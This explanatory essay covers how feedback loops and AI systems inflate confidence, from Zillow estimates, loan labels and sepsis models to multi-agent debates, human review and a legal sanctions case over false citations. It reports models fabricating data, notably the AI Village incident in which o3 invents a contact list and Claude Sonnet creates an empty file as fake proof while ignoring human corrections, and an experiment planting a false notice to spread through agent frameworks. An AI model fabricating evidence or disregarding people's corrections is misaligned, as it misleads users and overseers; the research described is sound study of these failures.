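The American property website Zillow publishes an estimate of each home's value, called a Zestimate, with a range around it. Sellers and buyers look at the Zestimate, and Zillow then uses sale prices to update its estimates and measure their error. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) models this loop mathematically, and in the model the estimate becomes overconfident.

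Let $v$ be the price a home would fetch if nobody saw the estimate, $z$ the estimate, and $\alpha$ the weight that buyers and sellers give it. Leaving out random noise, the sale price is $p=(1-\alpha)v+\alpha z$, so

$$p-z=(1-\alpha)(v-z).$$

The measured error is the true error multiplied by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the weight people give the estimate. If they give it a weight of one half, it looks twice as accurate as it is.

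People also give an estimate more weight when its published error is smaller. In Malik and Manzoor's worked example, homes cost about a million dollars, people's own valuations are typically off by \$10,000, and the algorithm's measured error is \$20,000 before anyone sees its estimates.

| Stage | Weight on the estimate | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0 | \$20,000 |
| First round | 0.20 | \$16,000 |
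| Second round | 0.28 | about \$14,400 |
| Eventually | 0.50 | \$10,000 |

The true error is about \$18,700 throughout. If a more accurate algorithm's measured error starts at less than about twice people's own, people rely on it more and more until they follow it completely. The measured error is then zero, and sale prices no longer reflect what people would have paid without the algorithm. This extreme result assumes that buyers and sellers believe the published error and that the company never corrects it. According to the paper, people who understood this feedback loop would rely on the estimate less, but the algorithm would still be overconfident.

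Field data confirm that the loop exists. Malik and Manzoor found that raising a Zestimate by \$10,000 raised the expected sale price by about \$1,500. By the formula above, that would make the measured error only 15% too small. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, studied sales in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. They used sudden changes to Zillow's algorithm in 2019, which moved the estimates for reasons unrelated to the market. A 1% rise in a home's Zestimate raised its list price by 0.733%. Once the list price was set, a further 1% rise added only 0.081% to the sale price.

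But Fu and colleagues found that errors did not last. In their simulations, disturbances faded because each step passed on only part of the error and because Zillow averages over similar homes. They also compared neighbourhoods where prices jumped at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic with those where prices dropped, and the differences disappeared within months.

This is good evidence against lasting price errors, but it does not settle whether the estimates are overconfident. Malik and Manzoor also expect mistakes about individual homes to fade, but they worry that the measured error is too small on average. Fu and colleagues quote Zillow's 2022 claim of a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for others. Once a home is on the market, its Zestimate takes the list price into account, and the seller may have based that price on an earlier Zestimate. Some of the apparent accuracy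 therefore probably comes from the Zestimate and the list price influencing each other. Measuring how much would require sales of homes whose Zestimates neither the buyer nor the seller had seen.

### Mistakes that never come to light

A decision can also determine whether anyone learns the outcome. A lender finds out whether an approved applicant repays, but not whether a refused applicant would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

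Suppose a model predicts that 600 of 1,000 loan applicants will repay and 400 will default. The lender approves the 600 and refuses the 400. If 540 of the approved applicants repay, the model's recorded accuracy is 90%. But if 60% of the refused applicants would also have repaid, the model was right about only 160 of them, and its accuracy over all 1,000 was 70%. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 54%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 94%, if none would. Ten times as many applicants would not narrow that range, because the lender still would not know how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

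Medical records can make a model look more accurate than it is, because a patient nobody tests may be recorded as healthy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A model flags 100 patients, of whom 50 are ill, and doctors test only those 100. The hospital records 50 cases, all flagged by the model, so the model appears to have caught every case even though it missed half. Some of the missed patients will return with symptoms, so the hospital may eventually discover part of the error.

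### Which loops distort what

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops by the part of the pipeline that a decision affects.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who appears next time | People with foreign accents abandon a voice assistant that misunderstands them | The data, which lose some groups |
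| Individual | The person | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions | The people whom the data describe |
| Feature | What the system observes about the person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | The data used as inputs |
| Outcome | The result | A high interest rate makes a borrower default | The recorded outcome |
| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training or test data | A lender learns only about borrowers it approved | The data and the evaluation |

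Selective labels belong in the last row. The cancer example is an outcome loop, although Pagan and colleagues would count it as a loop only if the hospital reused the outcomes, for instance to retrain the model.

Users' agreement also fits best under outcome loops, but the classification leaves out a difference from the cancer example. Withholding treatment changes the patient's actual outcome, while accepting a wrong label changes only the record. Someone who has not seen the model's suggestion can recheck the label later, but nobody can find out whether an untreated patient would have survived with treatment.

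Pagan and colleagues define evaluation bias as testing a model on cases that don't represent the people it is used on. They link this bias only to the machine-learning model loop, but other loops can also make an evaluation misleading. If people whom a voice assistant often misunderstands stop using it, its average error rate falls even though the assistant hasn't improved. In the paper's simulation of a recommender system, users left if they received no recommendation. One group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89, and the users who stayed were those already interested in what the platform recommended.

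Feedback can also correct errors. In another of their simulations, the system began by underestimating one group's interest in a video. The underestimate disappeared as the system recommended the video and recorded who clicked.

### Measurements from hospitals

The early Epic sepsis model did no better than chance once researchers excluded the scores it produced after doctors had shown that they suspected sepsis. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares this with results for an updated version of the model. The updated model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for an antibiotic, a lactate test or a culture. It therefore seems to depend much less on doctors' recorded suspicions, though some doctors may have suspected sepsis before they ordered anything.

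Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations that tested models using only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. These models performed almost as well as published models that used full health records. Much of what a model learns from a hospital's records may therefore be what the staff have already noticed, which is of little help to a doctor who has yet to spot a problem.

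Doctors' actions can also help define the outcome a model predicts. For example, if a hospital counts the first antibiotic as the start of sepsis, an alert that prompts a doctor to give an antibiotic helps create the event that confirms the alert.

These measurements concern the information that goes into a model. They don't show whether its alerts changed what happened to patients, which a test for self-fulfilling predictions would need to establish. For such a test, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers can see the predictions and comparing how their patients fare.

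## How several AI models working together inflate confidence

When outcomes are known late or never, developers often use other AI models to check a model's answer. In a chain, each model works from the previous model's output. One might look up documents, another might draft an answer, and a third might review the draft. In a group, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, and then vote or keep talking until they agree. In both cases, the user usually sees a single answer that several models seem to have endorsed.

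*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives two reasons why models may agree on a wrong answer. Models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes even without communicating. When they communicate, they also tend to move towards the majority's answer.

### How many votes five models cast

Suppose that $n$ models each make an estimate, that their errors all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that every pair of errors has the same correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

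$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent estimates would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Five models whose errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.6$ count as $5/3.4$, or about 1.5, independent models. Adding models soon stops helping because, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out, the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is about 1.67 here.

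The formula describes how noisy a panel's average is. It does not give the chance that a unanimous panel is right, which also depends on how the errors come to be correlated. Suppose each model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. On 60% of the questions, chosen at random, something the models have in common makes them all give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. On the other 40%, they answer independently. The correlation between any two models' errors is then 0.6.

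| Models, all agreeing | Effective votes | Share right if errors were independent | Share right in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 93% | 74% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 99% | 73% |
| 9 | 1.6 | 99.9% | 71% |

A user who took nine agreeing models for independent sources would be overconfident by 29 points. This is the double counting of the two-source example on a larger scale. The last column falls as the panel grows because nine independent models would rarely all agree, so when nine do agree, the cause is almost always something they share. (The same correlation can arise in other ways. If questions range gradually from those that fool no model to those that fool every model, five unanimous models could be right 79% of the time.)

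Measured correlations are high enough that many model votes can count as only two or three independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The two effective votes in its title imply an average correlation of about 0.44. The paper limits its estimates to those models and questions. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses models to check product labels for online shops, estimates that its 21 combinations of model and prompt count as about 2.6 votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already in use.

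Reid and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues' study of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure is a rate of agreement, not a correlation, so it cannot go into the formula.

### Debates in which both sides expect to win

Only one side can win a debate, so half of all debaters win. If their average confidence in winning is above 50%, they are overconfident, and researchers can tell without knowing who won.

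Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. After each opening, rebuttal and closing speech, the models privately bet between 0 and 100 on their own victory, and the researchers read these bets as probabilities. The average bet rose from 72.9% to 77.7% and then to 83.3%. Since only one side can win a debate, an accurate average would be 50%, so the debaters were overconfident by an average of 23 points at the start and 33 at the end.

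In 37 of the 60 debates, both sides finished with at least 75% confidence. The paper calls this logically impossible, which is slightly too strong for a single debate. Each model bet before reading its opponent's latest speech, and two sides with different information can both have good reason to think they are ahead. But over many debates, calibrated debaters would average 50% confidence.

The researchers also had each model debate a copy of itself, in three versions.

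| Debate | Average confidence, opening | Average confidence, closing | Debates with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies, told that the opponent is equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, also told that the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, each seeing the other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Even models that had just been told their exact chance of winning became surer as the debate went on.

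In the main experiment, the models were already overconfident by 23 points before they read anything by their opponents, so the exchange cannot have caused that part. Their overconfidence grew by another ten points during the debate, but it is unclear whether the opponent caused the increase. Writing more arguments for its own side might have been enough to raise a model's confidence, and no version of the experiment tested this by having a model write three speeches unopposed. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they rated their confidence in winning a debate on an assigned side, which is different from confidence in a fact. People are overconfident about debates too, and Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average.

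### Surer after every round

Models that are trying to agree also become more confident, including when they are wrong. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave 7,300 tasks to groups of open models, usually three, five or seven per group. The tasks included medical questions, financial calculations and programming. In the first round, each model answered alone and stated its confidence. In up to four more rounds, it saw the others' answers, confidence and explanations, and could revise its own answer.

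Confidence rose by an average of 5.5 points, to 93.1, when the final answer was right, and by 10.5 points, to 89.3, when it was wrong. Confidence must have started at about 88 and 79, so the gap between right and wrong cases shrank from about 9 points to 4, partly because a model that starts at 88 has less room to rise. A user who sees 89% confidence on one answer and 93% on another has little reason to doubt the first.

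Models might become surer merely by answering the same question repeatedly. To control for this, *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared copies of one model that debated each other against copies that each revised their answers alone. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well after debate than after solitary revision. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, for example, Llama was 9.3 points more confident when right than when wrong after revising alone, but only 7.4 points more confident after debating.

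However, most of the overconfidence in that experiment was present even without debate. In the worst case, copies of a model called Ministral debated the arithmetic problems and ended with an average confidence of 98.1%, although only 14.4% of their answers were right. In more than half of the Ministral teams, all the copies stated the same confidence, so weighting their votes by confidence would have made no difference.

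### Errors shared from the start and errors from discussion

The models in Pitre and colleagues' experiment gave their first-round answers before they communicated, so those answers help separate initial errors from errors that discussion created. The table covers the tasks other than programming.

| Majority in the first round | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 35.0% | 3.6% |
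| Wrong | 20.7% | 40.6% |

Groups seldom switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Of those that finished wrong, 92% had started with a wrong majority. Discussion raised accuracy overall, from 39% for the initial majority to 56% for the final answer.

Conformity caused harm mostly by preserving wrong answers. In 13.5% of debates, at least one model in the minority began with the right answer, but the group still finished with a wrong one. These cases made up about three in ten of the failures. Their share rose with group size, from 11.4% of debates with three models to 17.7% with seven, while the share of debates in which a right minority prevailed over a wrong majority fell from 7.9% to 2.5%.

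Discussion helped most on medical questions, where some of the groups could consult textbooks. Of all medical debates, 56% went from a wrong majority to a right answer, but about half included a model that failed to give an answer at some point, so some of this improvement may come from filling in missing answers. On ethical questions, where the models had only one another's opinions to go on, the share of right answers fell from 70.5% to 61.5%.

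Groups of models that agree quickly are more often right. Debates that ended after one round produced the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer ones. Easy questions probably explain much of the difference. But a user who sees only the final consensus can't tell whether the models agreed immediately or after four rounds of persuasion.

### A reviewer that copies the draft

In a chain, errors can accumulate even if every step is well calibrated. Suppose a task has five steps, each is right 90% of the time, and all five must be right. If errors are independent, the whole task succeeds 59% of the time. If errors always occur in the same runs, it succeeds 90% of the time. Correlated errors therefore make a chain more reliable, although they make a vote less informative. A user who sees only "90% confident" at the last step can't tell which case applies.

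Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration for the whole run. When they examined four models working through tasks of up to 50 steps, the models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a simple estimate based on the step number. Averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

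A reviewer at the end of the chain is supposed to catch such errors. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a second model resists a wrong draft when it has its own evidence, such as retrieved documents or a description of a database. The researchers first identified the questions that the second model answered correctly without the draft in at least two of three attempts, then showed it the draft.

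Across five reviewing models and five sets of questions, the draft turned 297 of 2,667 such answers (11.1%) from right to wrong. The rate was 32% for the worst combination of model and questions. For wrong drafts alone, the overall rate must be higher than 11.1%, because the draft was right on many of the 2,667 questions. In 77 of 82 cases that the researchers checked, the reviewer gave the same wrong answer as the draft.

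The errors appear to come from seeing the draft rather than from answering a second time. When GPT-4o mini wrote database queries, it abandoned 17 right answers after seeing the draft but only 2 when it tried again without the draft. Reversing the draft's conclusion also changed the reviewer's accuracy in the expected direction in all 11 combinations tested.

Two obvious precautions failed. Describing the draft as "unverified tool output" made no detectable difference, whereas the people in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment changed their answers much more often when they thought the advice came from an AI. Having the reviewer answer before it saw the draft did not protect it from wrong drafts either. Gong and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, but their results matter to a user deciding how much to trust a reviewer's approval, because that approval adds no evidence if the reviewer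 has copied the draft.

Longer chains and larger networks can spread one error to every model. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular frameworks for coordinating several models by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first model's instructions. In five frameworks, every model ended up repeating or relying on the notice, even in some systems with a reviewer. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached every model, while one planted in a subordinate model reached only 10% or 16% of models.

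This experiment measures how far an error spreads once it is in the system. It provides little evidence about how often such errors arise, because the researchers put the notice in instructions that models are trained to follow. The other models may also have had no way to check the notice.

Reid and colleagues describe an error that arose spontaneously. In mid-2025, four models were organizing an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other models treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using models from different companies therefore does not reliably prevent false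 consensus.

### When more models help

Several models can still do better than one. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its 21 members, even though together they were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, reviewers that would otherwise have been wrong often answered correctly after seeing a correct draft. Counting votes may provide much of the benefit of a group. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) cites recent work in which the gains from debate were unstable and often came more from combining answers than from exchanging arguments.

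Access to outside evidence made the largest difference in Pitre and colleagues' experiments. On questions that required combining several facts, letting the models retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of models from three to seven did not reduce it significantly. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) reports a similar result with six models that discussed 1,317 factual questions for five rounds. Without safeguards, discussion amplified false claims by a factor of 1.34. When the system checked claims against outside sources, gave less weight to unreliable models and sometimes isolated them, the factor fell to 1.08 and accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.7%. These figures, taken from the abstract, combine the effects of all these changes, so they do not show how much the outside checks contributed.

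Sharing confidence can help if that confidence reflects how often each model is right. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) reports about 20% more corrected errors when one pair of models exchanged confidence scores. But when two models disagreed, their raw scores often didn't indicate which was right. Platt scaling, which adjusts a model's scores to fit a record of its right and wrong answers, was a fairly dependable remedy. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) instead trains models to state calibrated confidence during a debate and to use the confidence other models state.

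### What people conclude from a consensus

In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people predicted incomes, reoffending and dating choices with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right exactly 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five did not improve accuracy further. They relied too much on the advice when the AIs largely agreed, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform.

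Agreement among advisers is often a good reason to trust them a little more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested a case where it was not, using advice that one AI had based on different types of data. The AI was right 75% of the time whether those types agreed or conflicted, but participants still followed its advice more often when the types agreed.

Neither result shows how sure people became, but *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) did measure confidence. Each of 127 people discussed factual claims and policy preferences in a group chat with three copies of GPT-4o, whose positions the researchers had assigned. For one group of participants, all three copies opposed the participant throughout. For another, two supported the participant and one dissented. For a third, the two supporters switched sides one after the other.

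On the factual claims, confidence rose faster when all three models agreed than when one dissented. Midway through, the difference was 0.67 to 0.80 standard deviations. People were therefore more confident after unanimous opposition than after support from two of the three models. When the supporters switched sides, confidence rose later, but by the end it was also higher than in the group with a lone dissenter. People may have taken the gradual agreement as accumulating evidence, although the researchers had scripted it.

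Lee and Lee measured an increase in people's confidence, but their published results do not compare that confidence with accuracy. The claim that a consensus of models makes people overconfident is therefore an inference from this increase and from the experiments on reliance. When the models sounded repetitive or scripted, however, people often suspected coordinated pressure and kept their original view, and some dismissed the models that supported them as "yes-men".

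## Whether human review in organisations corrects the error

Many organisations deal with an AI model's mistakes by having a person approve its answers. A doctor confirms the diagnosis, a loan officer signs the refusal, or a senior lawyer reads the brief before it goes to court. This arrangement, known as keeping a human in the loop, relies on the reviewer to catch the model's errors and leave its correct answers unchanged.

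Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a manager knows this. The manager adds a human reviewer and expects them to correct eight of the ten errors, which would make 98 decisions right. The reviewer instead corrects two errors and changes two right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy is still 90%, but the manager is now 98% confident, so the review has made the manager overconfident by eight points.

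More generally, let $a$ be the share of the model's answers that are right, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and $s$ the share of right answers that she spoils. Review changes accuracy by

$$(1-a)c-as,$$

which is positive only if $c/s>a/(1-a)$. With a model that is right 90% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. With a model that is right 99% of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

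### What a reviewer needs

To review a model's answers well, a reviewer needs evidence that the model did not use, because whatever misled the model may otherwise mislead her too. She needs time to look at that evidence and the authority to overrule the model. She also has to find out later whether the answers were right, or she can't learn which ones to doubt.

Disagreeing with a model can take more work than agreeing. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), a second person must validate any change an official makes to the estimate. The paper cites a report that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. The system doesn't display the 18%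 figure, so officials probably don't know it.

The two figures suggest rubber-stamping but do not prove it. A prisoner with an 18% chance of reoffending may still be much more dangerous than average, so an official could reasonably agree that the risk is high. Experiments in which the researchers know the right answer are a better test.

### More confident and slightly less accurate

In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a mathematics test. The participants saw nine facts about each high-school student, such as family background and favourite subject. For each block of five students, they chose to get recommendations from either a statistical model or another person. They knew both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the recommendations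 unchanged, while the other could adjust them.

| | Had to submit the recommendation | Could adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over a person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in their predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |
| Average error | 17.4 percentiles | 18.0 percentiles |

Being able to make adjustments made people more willing to use the model and more confident in the result, but slightly less accurate. The confidence ratings are not probabilities, so the table does not show how overconfident people were. They gave these ratings at the end, without having learned how accurate their predictions were.

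These reviewers adjusted 63% of the recommendations, but they were slightly less likely to adjust those with large errors. They changed 60% of the recommendations that were off by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. Their changes were also smaller when the error was large (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). The source of the recommendation mattered less. Reviewers were equally likely to adjust the model's recommendations and the other person's, though they changed the model's by a little less.

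Reviewers probably missed the errors because they saw the same nine facts as the model. When a student with a discouraging profile scores near the top, for example, the model's prediction is badly wrong, and the same profile misleads the reviewer. The student's school marks might have exposed the mistake, but neither the model nor the reviewers had them. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts might review better than students do. They also point out that many real models use more information than a person can take in, which could make reviewing harder.

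### Judging before or after the model

Organisations can at least ask reviewers to give their own opinion before they see the model's. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI also gave its assessment, which in the third case contradicted the witnesses, who all agreed.

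Half the participants judged each case first, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed their judgement. The others saw the assessment before judging. The table covers the case where the AI was wrong.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Right when giving their own judgement | 66% | 37% |
| Right when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |

People judged much better before they had seen the faulty assessment. But many who had started with the right answer gave it up after seeing the AI's, and the difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, judging first again produced better opinions, but when people confirmed or changed the AI's assessments, about 30% in each group got all three faulty cases right. Answering first did not protect the AI reviewers in Gong and colleagues' experiments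 from a wrong draft either.

The faulty advice rarely persuaded people fully. In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 accepted the AI's wrong assessment. The published counts imply that another 67 settled on "medium", which made them less accurate but probably also less sure. Moving towards the middle is a sensible response when an adviser with an unknown record disagrees. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that review can fail, but little evidence that overconfidence is the cause. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people decide first, use the AI for a second opinion, and have a third party examine any disagreement.

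### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested whether doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically would still be misled by its errors. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included this training. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

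Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The flawed recommendations had planted errors in only three of the six cases. If those errors didn't lower scores in the other three cases, the gap in the cases with errors must have been about 28 points.

The trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives its aim as measuring automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. But no group worked without AI, so the gap may combine two effects. Some doctors may have dropped a correct diagnosis because of the bad advice, while others could not have solved the case alone and merely missed out on good advice. The trial's main outcomes were also measures of accuracy, so they do not show how sure the doctors were. (*Mitigating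 Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, tests a change to the way they review such recommendations.)

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. This experiment, too, compared good advice with bad, and the AI was wrong unusually often.

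*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides contrary evidence from ordinary practice. It reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of a patient before the consultation. Their clinical notes were almost impossible to tell apart from those of doctors who did not receive one, which the researchers take as evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. That seems right about copying, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed. The comparison also does not show what happened when the chatbot was wrong.

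### When the outcome comes too late to explain

Learning the outcomes helps a reviewer only if she can work out which decision caused them. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) examines this problem using a naval battle game. Its analysis covers 26 people who each played six games. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, a player divided five aircraft between defending her own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence and another recommended how many to use for attack. Each had information about only its own part of the battle.

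The timing of the defence had the most effect on the score. Players did best when they sent defenders out late and gradually, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending them immediately and together. After a bad game, players who kept the same approach to defence often switched from attacking early, as the attack adviser recommended, to attacking late, even though it was their defence that needed changing.

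Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser. They infer this from how players acted, and did not analyse the questionnaires in which players rated each adviser. They also identified the best strategy from the scores in these games, without proving that it was best. The games varied in difficulty too, so a player might have changed tactics for reasons other than blaming an adviser. Still, working out who was at fault is a familiar problem in organisations. If a patient gets worse weeks after two models, a junior doctor and a consultant have all contributed to a decision, nobody can tell from the bad outcome alone whose judgement needs correcting.

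### How each party comes to rely on the others

Developers, reviewers and managers can each do their jobs as instructed and still let errors through. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, sets out a theory of accidents built around this possibility. The theory, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person or a machine, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller's beliefs about the process are called its process model. Accidents can happen because this model is wrong, even if no part has broken.

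The theory's method is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). An analyst first names the loss to prevent, then draws the control structure, which shows who acts on whom and what feedback returns. Next, she asks how each action could be unsafe. In a hospital where doctors review a model's diagnoses, a doctor might fail to overrule a wrong diagnosis, overrule a right one, or overrule the model only after treatment has begun. She might also stop checking too soon because the first ten answers were right, as they were in the mammogram experiment.

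Finally, the analyst asks why a competent person would do these things. The table shows a simplified control structure for the hospital and the feedback that could be missing.

| Who | What they control | Feedback they need | Feedback they may get instead | What they may come to believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model | Its errors in use | How often reviewers accept its answers | Reviewers catch the errors |
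| Reviewer | One patient's diagnosis | What happened to the patient | None | The developer has tested the model thoroughly |
| Manager | Staff, time and rules for review | How many errors reviewers catch | The share of cases that someone reviewed | Both safeguards work |

Each belief in the last column is reasonable for someone with only that feedback. But the developer is relying on the reviewer, the reviewer on the developer, and the manager on both. A high acceptance rate reassures all three, although it is a poor measure of accuracy. The manager may even conclude that reviews are going smoothly and allow less time for each, which would probably raise the acceptance rate further. (A hospital that regularly audited its diagnoses would have better feedback than this.)

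### From one law firm's outline to a court filing

Lawyers at two American firms relied on one another in this way in 2025. They represented Jacquelyn Lacey in a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm and wanted internal documents that the company claimed were privileged. The federal court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, to handle the dispute. His sanctions order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025) and the lawyers' sworn statements show how false citations got into a brief.

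On 9 April, Trent Copeland, a partner at the firm Ellis George, emailed an outline of the argument to colleagues at K&L Gates. He was busy preparing for another trial and didn't tell them he had done some of the research with Google Gemini, CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool. He later said he had believed his notes were accurate, and that he could not tell whether a tool had produced the errors or he had copied something incorrectly. Wilner attributed the problem to the lawyers' use of AI.

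The K&L Gates lawyers put material from the outline into the brief. According to Copeland, they added most of the other case law themselves. They did not know that he had used AI and did not ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Checking three citations at random would have had about a 72% chance of finding at least one of the nine.

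Wilner received the brief around noon on 14 April. He found it persuasive, or at least intriguing, and went to Westlaw to read the decisions it cited. He could not find one of the cases, or a long quotation that the brief attributed to another. At about 4 p.m. he emailed the lawyers to ask about both. About two hours later they sent a new version without them, and an associate said they had been "inadvertently included". The new version still contained around half a dozen AI errors. Wilner did not learn that AI was involved until after he had ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath.

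Copeland said he had assumed someone had checked the citations, while his colleagues had relied on some of those in his outline. Each time the material changed hands, its origin became less clear and it gained the authority of whoever passed it on. A lawyer might well look up a case that a chatbot had suggested. She has less reason to suspect one in a partner's outline, and a judge has still less reason to suspect one in a signed brief, because American lawyers who file a document certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Confidence in the citations could therefore grow at every step without anyone checking them.

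Wilner's email provided the missing feedback, but the lawyers treated it as being about only two citations and did not recheck the rest. His review worked because he compared the brief with a separate source, had time to do so and could demand an explanation. Even so, he wrote that he had nearly put the false material into a judicial order.

He struck out the briefs, refused the disclosure that Lacey had asked for, and ordered the two firms to pay \$31,100. He did not penalise any individual lawyer, calling the affair "a collective debacle". The case is not evidence of how often review fails, because a successful citation check does not lead to a sanctions order. No one involved put a number on their confidence, so their overconfidence can only be inferred from what they were willing to file.

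### What European law requires

Copeland already knew the California State Bar's guidance on AI and understood that he had to double-check his sources. European law also addresses reviewers' awareness of the risk. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

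The Act therefore covers authority well. Neither article explicitly demands separate evidence, enough time or news of outcomes for the reviewer, although a court might decide that oversight without them is not effective. Another provision makes providers monitor how their systems perform after sale, but what a provider learns does not necessarily reach the person reviewing individual cases. The trial in Pakistan is a reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since its doctors had practised evaluating AI critically and still did worse with faulty advice. (All of them had taken the course, so it may have helped without solving the problem.)

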